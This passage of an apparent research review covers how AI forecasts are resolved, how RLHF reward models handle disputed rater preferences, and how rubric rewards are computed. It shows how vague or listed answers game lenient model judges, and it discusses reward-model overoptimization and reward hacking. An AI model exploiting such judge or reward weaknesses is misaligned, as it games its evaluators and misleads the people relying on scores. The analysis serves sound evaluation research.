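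A shared definition doesn't remove every disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median chance of it arriving by 2100 was 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. Yet the median date for AI displacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. The vague phrase "main force" may explain part of that gap, but the groups also gave other reasons for it, such as different expectations of how well society would respond to the dangers.

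### Expert panels and fixed tests

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, announced in 2019, was an attempt to handle forecasts that resist precise criteria. Researchers with expertise in AI would volunteer to rule on questions from any forecasting project, and an organisation called Parallel Forecast would manage the requests. The founders wanted the Council to take four kinds of question:

- what AI could have done if somebody had tried
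- whether results on different benchmarks were comparable
- what a technical term such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" covered
- how plausible a research plan would seem to a particular evaluator in a few years

In 2000, someone forecast that a program would teach itself to play Othello at a superhuman level by 2020. The technology very probably existed by then, but nobody had built the program, so a strict grader would have marked the forecast wrong. The Atari clause in the weakly-general-AI question has the same fault. A council could fix it by ruling on what a system would do if somebody ran the test.

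The Council launched as a trial and seems to have faded away. Forecasters writing in 2021 still described it as a proposal, and it doesn't appear to have settled any well-known dispute. Its failure to catch on is weak evidence about whether expert judgment works, because it was a volunteer body with no platform of its own and depended on others to send it questions.

Even the result of a fixed test depends on how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A forecast that some model would pass 90% in 2026 would be right or wrong depending on the harness. Constantin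 (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. Reliability thresholds can matter just as much. Huxiu reports that Astra can do 12-hour tasks alone if it has to succeed half the time, but only 70-minute tasks if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

Experts can allow for an irrelevant obstacle that a test's designers didn't foresee, but not everyone trusts them. One Manifold user refused to bet on a market that required agreement among "industry experts", saying such experts are biased. A panel can also tie, as Surge's did over the llama. An eleventh member would have broken the tie, but the result would have depended on whom Surge added.

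For most questions, a fixed test plus a named judge for any wording the test leaves open is probably better than either alone. The image bet had both, and people could check most of Gwern's ruling against the pictures. It would have gone more smoothly if the bettors had also agreed in advance how to judge a few borderline images. A panel is harder to avoid for a question such as whether AI has become "general", because any short list of tests leaves out most of what people care about. People with no stake in the answer should choose the panel's members, who should publish how their votes split.

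### Famous disputes and complete lists

A single well-documented dispute can show how a criterion fails (the Atari clause, for example, depends on somebody running a test), but not how often criteria fail. Disputes become famous because the forecaster is prominent, the result is close or the losing side complains, while nobody writes articles about the many questions that resolve without dispute.

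Faults in resolution criteria can also go unnoticed when nobody complains. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that Cotra had decided by the summer that this was clearly wrong, but found the case more ambiguous than expected when returning to score it. Otherwise, the prediction would have been recorded as simply wrong.

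Choosing famous predictions can distort accuracy figures too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September (20%) had come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every forecast it makes. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count as hits. The two sources also cover different forecasters, so the gap between 20% and 48% can't be attributed to fame alone. The 13 partial hits suggest that roughly one in five verdicts in a complete list is debatable, though these grades were self-assigned.

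In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus for a tournament, and Prieto (2023) found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, so at most 38% were unclear. The real share was probably much lower, because some questions had horizons of more than six years and were not yet due.

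## Letting AI systems resolve forecasts

Expert panels and named judges can rule on a few important predictions, but testing an AI forecaster takes hundreds or thousands of questions, because each one yields only a single yes or no. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert resolve 100 questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each even with AI assistance. At that rate, their full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Instead, they built a system in which AI agents write the questions, check them and look up the answers.

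### From news story to verdict

The system started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. An agent with web access read each one and drafted up to seven questions, for a total of 14,073. A second agent researched each draft and added precise resolution criteria. Separate agents then rated every question on three points:

- quality, meaning that better research and judgment should lead to better forecasts
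- ambiguity, meaning whether the criteria would give a clear answer
- resolvability, meaning whether another agent could find that answer

A question needed the top rating on all three to be kept. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11%. A typical one asked whether a British sentencing bill would receive Royal Assent by December 31, 2025.

In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question separately. Two had identical instructions and the third had different ones. When they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions (8.7%), a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. The two with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while the third disagreed with each of them on about 100, so much of the disagreement was variation between runs. The system resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, and annulled five.

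The system made four errors on the expert's 100 questions, which were a random sample of the 1,499. It recorded one no as a yes and one yes as a no, and it answered two questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (They treat all error rates as equally likely beforehand, which amounts to adding one error and one correct verdict to the sample, so the estimate is 5/102.) The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulling, which gives an estimate of 3.9% for the share of all questions that did, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

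Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% favorably with the 8% of questions that Metaculus has historically annulled. But the interval around 3.9% includes 8%, and some Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for an assumption to fail.

Outside forecasters also reviewed 149 of the questions. They rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper reports that they accepted 122, or 75.2%, but the correct count is probably 112, which matches the percentage and brings the total to 149. The 8.1% judged flawed is about twice the estimated share of questions needing annulment. The difference could be chance, but a flawed question can also resolve cleanly if the situation that would expose the flaw never occurs.

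### A resolver that never gives up

On their own, the three Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Opus, the tiebreaker, which saw only the questions that the Gemini agents had disagreed about. If 3.9% of the full set needed annulling, the correct number of annulments would be about 58.

The expert called for annulment in three cases, and in all three the data the criteria relied on were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one question. For the other two, the permitted sources never published the figure, a fault in the criteria that the resolvability check had missed. Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

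One question was whether the US transportation department would list any new road-safety grants on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. Answering it in January requires knowing what the pages showed during that period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognized that it couldn't verify this or found archived copies of the pages. Gemini found a "last updated" date within the period on the current page and gave an answer.

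An AI resolver that gives every question a yes or a no hides bad criteria, because annulments are one of the main signs of them. An unusable question looks the same in the records as a good one, and its arbitrary verdict counts toward forecasters' scores. The annulment rate falls to zero, which a question writer could easily take as proof that the wording is fine.

The resulting errors may also be biased in one direction, because an agent that searches for an obscure event and finds nothing tends to conclude that the event didn't happen. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because the answer was in a database and not in the news. A forecaster who noticed this bias could score better by lowering their probabilities for all obscure events.

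Requiring the resolver to cite a permitted source for each verdict, and to annul the question if it finds none, would have caught the two questions with missing figures. But a strict version of this rule would also annul many questions that should resolve "no", since few sources report that a minor event did not happen.

### When resolution errors could change a ranking

Bosse and colleagues used their resolved questions to compare AI forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. A wrong verdict changes the gap between two forecasters only to the extent that their forecasts differ on that question, so the 4.9% error rate in verdicts can't be compared directly with the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

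For example, suppose the resolver wrongly records a yes when one forecaster said 70% and another said 60%. With the correct verdict, the first would have scored 0.13 worse than the second. With the wrong one, it scores 0.07 better, a swing of 0.20, or twice the difference between the forecasts. Over a whole set of questions, the gap therefore shifts by

2 × e × d

where e is the share of wrong verdicts and d is how much closer one forecaster was to those verdicts, on average. A missed annulment shifts the gap by at most the same amount. The table gives the d that would be needed for errors to account for the whole of an observed gap, at the estimated error rate and at the top of its interval.

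| Forecasters compared | Gap in Brier score | d needed with 4.9% errors | d needed with 9.8% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | 0.015 | 15 points | 8 points |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.030 | 31 points | 15 points |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 0.006 | 6 points | 3 points |

Errors unrelated to the forecasts are unlikely to produce a 15-point lean, so the order of the three main models is probably right. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini is much less certain.

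The first-place result is also weakened by Gemini 3 Pro being both the top forecaster and the main resolver. If it misreads a criterion in the same way in both roles, the mistake will improve its score. Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 of their random resamples of the questions, but every resample used the same verdicts, so the resampling doesn't test for errors in them. People could check the result with little effort by resolving the questions on which Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5's forecasts differed most, because errors on the others hardly affect the gap between their scores.

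### Several models and a human backstop

Three agents running on one model are likely to share its mistakes, so a panel of different models might do better. In May 2026, Tarun Kota tested this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 questions that the exchange Kalshi had already resolved. The panel consisted of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. All three received the same web sources for each question and had to answer yes or no.

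| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after reading each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

Taking a majority vote of the three models hardly helped. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, and Kalshi had resolved the question as yes. All three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

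The debate method did poorly in Kota's study, but apparently not because confident models talked others out of correct answers, as Kota claims. Reading each other's reasoning changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The models had already done badly in the first round, before any debate. When all three agreed in that round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the voting test. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the prompts, so comparing them doesn't show whether debate does harm.

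Disagreement among the models was more useful as a warning of possible error. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota therefore proposes letting the models resolve the safer cases and sending the rest to people.

| Questions the models settle | Number | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by majority vote | 1,189 | 82.9% | 203 | 0 |
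| Only unanimous ones | 978 | 88.3% | 114 | 211 |
| Only unanimous ones with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 | 626 |

At 13 minutes per question, people would need about 46 hours for the 211 questions and 136 hours for the 626. Kota worked out these rules after seeing the results, so they need testing on new questions. With the confidence-weighted vote, performance varied by subject, from 92.9% on sports to 58.0% on companies.

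Unanimous panels were still wrong on about one question in nine. That is a concern for Bosse and colleagues' system, which skips the tiebreaker when its three agents agree. However, its agents were stronger and could search the web themselves.

Kota's models could not call a question unanswerable, so when they split, the cause could be thin evidence or bad criteria. The person who receives the case has to work out which. In Kota's results, "accuracy" means only agreement with Kalshi, just as Wen and colleagues measured agreement with UMA's rulings.

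### Matching a free-text forecast to an event

Some tests ask an open question, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and the forecaster has to supply the answer rather than the probability of a stated event. A model judge then decides whether that answer matches what happened, a method researchers call answer matching. An exact text comparison would reject some correct answers because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, a forecaster might write "the FBI" where the answer key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation". *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark with yes/no and multiple-choice questions, uses a model judge only when the wording differs from the stored option.

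Matching an answer to a key is easier than judging it without one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared the two on mathematics problems using Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 when given the correct answer and 0.72 without it. On science and general-knowledge questions, models that were good at matching agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the researchers had first excluded questions that were too unspecific or had several correct answers, leaving 126 of the 198 questions in one science benchmark.

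The same method works well on short forecasts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model to answer questions drawn from news stories. They used one judge during training and a different one for the final test, so that learning the first judge's quirks would not raise the model's test score. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers to a set of 207 questions, and the researchers agreed with over 95% of the grades. If about a third of the answers were right, as on the final test, 97% agreement would mean a kappa of roughly 0.93.

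These questions were unusually easy to grade, though. The system that wrote them required a short, unique answer, and a second model threw out 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. About 65% of the remaining answers are names of people and places, such as "Marco Rubio" and "Kristi Noem", which a judge is unlikely to confuse.

### How a broad answer earns credit

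Suppose a forecaster answers the question "What change will there be in the government by the end of June?" with "a senior official resigns", and the finance minister resigns. The forecast is true, but it would also have been true if any of dozens of other officials had resigned. A judge will give it credit if it checks whether the forecast came true, but not if it checks whether the forecast identifies what happened. An instruction to check whether two answers "mean the same" allows either approach, especially if the judge is also told to be generous about wording.

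Researchers have written quite different instructions for their judges:

- Chandak and colleagues' matcher requires at least as much information as the answer key. "Labrador" matches "dog", but "dog" doesn't match "Labrador".
- *SanSi* (2026), which grades answers to factual questions, labels broader or narrower answers "partial" and lists of candidates "hedged", and gives credit for neither.
- *StanceFlip* (2026), which tests predictions about people changing their minds in conversation, also accepts an answer "contained within" the correct one.
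- *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026), a test of memory and not of forecasting, tells its judge to be lenient and accept partial answers that contain the key information.

"A senior official resigns" should fail under the first two sets of instructions but could easily pass under the last two. Even the strict versions differ on "Labrador" when the key is "dog", because *SanSi* counts a narrower answer as partial. Accepting narrower answers is risky in forecasting, because if the key says only "a minister resigns", a forecast naming the finance minister will match even if the defense minister resigned instead.

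A lenient judge also makes vagueness the best strategy. Chandak and colleagues use a scoring rule for free-text forecasts in which the forecaster gives one answer and a probability q. A matching answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and any other scores −q², so higher is better and q = 0 always scores 0. A forecaster whose answer has a probability p of matching does best by reporting q = p, for an expected score of p².

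Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the finance minister will resign and a 90% chance that some senior official will. Answering "the finance minister" has an expected score of 0.04, while answering "a senior official" has an expected score of 0.81 if the judge always accepts it. If the judge accepts such broad answers only a quarter of the time, the broad answer has a 22.5% chance of matching and an expected score of 0.05, which is still higher. The scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but it doesn't measure whether the answer was worth forecasting.

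Listing several possibilities in one answer has a similar effect. Chandak and colleagues' matcher allows a response to include "additional possible correct answers", so an answer such as "the finance minister or the central bank governor" might pass. They say they did not study whether models could game the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) handles lists by asking for up to five separate answers, with probabilities that add up to no more than 1. If one of five equally likely candidates is certain to get a job, a forecaster who gives each 20% scores 0.20, on a scale where a confident correct answer scores 1. Writing all five names as a single answer with a probability of 100% would also score 1 if the matcher accepted it. *Vela* (2026) instead counts each unmatched prediction against the forecaster, and it instructs its judge not to accept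 "broad topical similarity" as a match.

The same problem affects numerical forecasts. *WorldReasoner* counts a predicted range as accurate if the true value falls inside it, so a wide enough range is always accurate by that measure.

The simplest protection is to state in the question how specific the answer must be. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting questions do this by asking for a person's full name or a country, which rules out "a senior official" before judging begins. But this restricts the test to questions whose answers have a predictable form. Chandak and colleagues wanted open-ended forecasting partly because important events, such as scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, are hard to list in advance. Predicting such an event would probably take a paragraph, but they left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

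## Reward models trained on disputed preferences

Most people can say which of two long replies they prefer, though few could write an answer key for one. Developers therefore show raters a prompt with two answers, collect thousands of choices, fit a reward model to them and use its scores to train the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike training on a reward computed from an explicit rubric, RLHF often leaves raters to decide what an abstract word such as "helpful" means.

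### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a single score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the formula, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either answer when their scores are equal. The chance of choosing the higher-scored answer rises to 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that each rater has a private value for every answer and adds random noise to it when comparing answers. In training, however, developers pool all the raters' choices and fit one shared score for each answer.

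Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share s of raters chose A, the average loss for that pair is

−s × ln(P) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)

which is lowest when P equals s. The gap between the scores is then ln(s / (1 − s)), so a 60/40 split gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. (A real reward model scores thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so it won't match every split exactly.)

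Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have failed their driving test for the third time. Answer A explains how to rebook and what to practise, while answer B mostly sympathises. Of 100 raters asked which is more helpful, 60 choose A. This could happen because every rater leans slightly toward A and would choose it six times in ten. It could also happen because raters interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. If 60 raters want information and always choose A, and 40 want support and always choose B, the split and the reward gap of 0.41 are the same.

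With two camps, the gap depends only on their relative sizes. A developer who hired 40 raters who wanted information and 60 who wanted support would get a gap of −0.41 instead. The choices also don't show how strongly each rater prefers the chosen answer. If the larger camp would be nearly as happy with B, while the smaller one finds A cruel, B may be the better answer on average, but the reward model still scores A higher.

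Training then magnifies the gap. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the policy's starting probability for each answer by e^(b × r), where b is the strength of optimization. If the policy starts out writing A and B equally often, the odds of A become 1.5 to the power b.

| Optimization strength (b) | Share of replies like A |
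|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect, since it returns A whenever A is in the sample. Almost nobody is much worse off if everyone slightly prefers A, but if people are split into two groups with opposing preferences, the 40% who prefer the other reply nearly always get the one they would have rejected.

Asking the raters again would help tell the two cases apart. Raters who lean slightly would change their answer 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while members of the two camps would never change theirs. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't reveal whether people interpret a criterion differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative is consistent. A developer would have to interview the raters or analyze how their answers vary across many items to find that out.

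Majority voting makes the reward model overconfident. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of three will choose A 64.8% of the time, and a reward model trained on the panels' verdicts will learn a reward gap of 0.61 instead of the 0.41 it would learn from individual votes. With panels of five, the gap is 0.77.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

For *Diverging Preferences*, the best-known study of disputed preferences, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets. Setting aside slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 and 0.389 respectively. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

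| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Style causes far more disputes than mistakes do, which is evidence against treating disagreement as random noise. But the causes are hard to classify. When three of the researchers labelled new samples separately, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The table also covers the requests and answers but not the raters' instructions. A rule about when a longer answer is better might settle many disputes over length, or raters might ignore it.

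More recent datasets show similar disagreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, and ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law. The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and concludes that its own model, which scores 65.68%, fails mostly on ambiguous pairs. But a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If people split 60/40 on a pair, two raters agree only 52% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a rater 60% of the time. The paper's model may therefore have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

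People from similar backgrounds still disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on five qualities. Within every group they examined, whether defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, agreement on toxicity was low, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. A separate reward model for each group would therefore still have to average over a lot of disagreement.

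In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than choose one. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence could reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would have discarded an answer that most raters found acceptable. This doesn't show that most prompts have two distinct readings, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would also have left about 80% of prompts with two or more majority-approved answers.

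Some ratings don't reflect any settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person had given to very similar material on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whether removing them would produce a better reward model is unknown.

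Replacing people with a model judge tends to hide their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge pairs from MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs people agreed on.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer instead of a single winner. This avoids the exaggeration that majority voting causes and needs no new kind of model, but it requires several ratings per pair. It also can't distinguish a slight preference among raters from a split between two opposing groups. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores, so a disputed pair looks like a pair of nearly equal answers.

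In practice, the gap between a reward model's scores does not even shrink reliably when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identified the pairs of responses on which people strongly disagreed. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's choice.

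Their alternative predicts the mean and variance of each answer's reward. It raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices about as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model. Another version, which predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate at predicting choices. A filter with an AUROC of 0.65 would still miss many disputed pairs and flag many agreed ones.

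Pairwise choices alone can't determine the spread of an answer's reward. If each answer's reward follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing A depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. A 60/40 split is therefore consistent with both a gap of 0.25 and a spread of 1, and a gap of 2.5 and a spread of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer solve this, showing whether it meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one. If the standards are 0 and 1, and 84% of ratings meet the low one and 50% the high one, the mean must be 1 and the spread about 1. If only 69% meet the low one, the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 2.

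On four datasets with disputed preferences, this method improved both the reward models and the policies that Fang and colleagues trained or selected with them. The method needs extra labels, which the researchers got from other reward models and model judges. Those labels may not reflect where people disagree. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it represents two opposing groups as a single group with high uncertainty. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings often cluster or polarize, and trains a model that can predict several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often for answers that divided people more.

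Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and weight them so that the total weight of the models preferring each answer matches the share of people who prefer it. For the driving-test replies, a model with a weight of 0.6 might prefer A and one with a weight of 0.4 might prefer B. This matched people's votes more closely than the best possible single reward model that always picks one winner. But infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same votes, so the method could produce two opposed camps when every rater has only a slight preference. Halpern and colleagues accept this because they aim to match the votes, not to find the real groups. The developer also has to train a policy for each reward model, then decide whether to show users several answers, let them choose a policy or pick one at random.

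### Dropping disputed pairs

Many developers instead remove the disagreement before training. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. Along with other filtering, this raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 but discarded about half of all ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to pairs of answers. It also dropped any pair whose three closest ratings were still far apart, on the grounds that the task might be "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.890.

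That figure is weak evidence of how clear the criteria were. If five people choose between two answers, at least three must agree, so keeping the three closest choices would give perfect agreement even if everyone tossed a coin. The six-point preference scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference* weakens this effect, but the filtering still raises kappa. If three people judging the driving-test replies wanted information and two wanted support, keeping the closest three would leave a unanimous vote for A.

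Reward models trained on the filtered data scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had also recruited specialist raters and gathered more varied tasks, so the filtering may not have caused the improvement.

Ali and colleagues compared the options more directly by handling the same toxicity ratings in five ways and training models on the resulting preferences, without a separate reward model. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Each answer had 3.1 raters on average, so keeping every rating supplied about three times as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

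Dropping disputed pairs makes more sense for evaluation than for training. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by a model judge. In 21 of them, some models refused and others complied, and the judge always favored complying. Removing such prompts from the benchmark stops it from penalizing a developer's deliberate policy on refusals, but removing them from training leaves the model with no guidance on how to answer them.

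### Over-optimizing a reward model

Much of the work on how errors in a reward model affect training goes back to a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Because human ratings are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were really improving.

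The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks and less decline.

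Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the result to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. In a theory developed by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons or the KL divergence the developer allows, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising that number to about the fourth power. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted dependence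 on data well. The trend held when they added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

These experiments don't measure the effect of ambiguous criteria. In the original experiment, the gold model gave each answer one score and always preferred the higher, so no pair was disputed. The proxies went wrong even though their labels were perfectly consistent. The paper explicitly excludes errors from labels that don't match what people want. Aouad and colleagues added disagreement, but only as independent noise around a single gold score, which more labels can average out. When raters fall into two camps, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the 60/40 split.

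A more relevant experiment would use two gold models, one for each reading of "helpful", and mix their labels 60/40. Tracking both gold scores as the policy trains would show whether the score for the less popular reading stops improving or falls from the start.

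## What models learn when a rubric is the reward

A learned reward model infers from people's choices what makes an answer good. A rubric states the criteria, so a developer can see which ones earned an answer its reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of training on rubrics, language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each prompt and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 now seem to use similar criteria in training, though they often document this only in part.

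### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A model judge sets g to 1 if the criterion holds for an answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = (sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

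The result lies between 0 and 1. An answer earns points for what it should do and for faults it avoids.

Suppose someone who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends checking with a pharmacist or doctor | +3 | No | 0 |
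| Suggests more than the dose on the packet | −2 | No | 2 |

This answer gets 7 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.7.

Most of the experiments below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose three answers get 0.7, as above, and a fourth gets 0.5 because it explains the effect on blood pressure but suggests too high a dose. The average is 0.65, so training makes the fourth answer less likely. But if the judge wrongly decides that the fourth answer recommends a pharmacist, its reward rises to 0.8 and the average to 0.725. That one wrong verdict out of twelve causes training to make the dangerous answer more likely and the three safer ones less likely.

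### A weak judge and a strong judge

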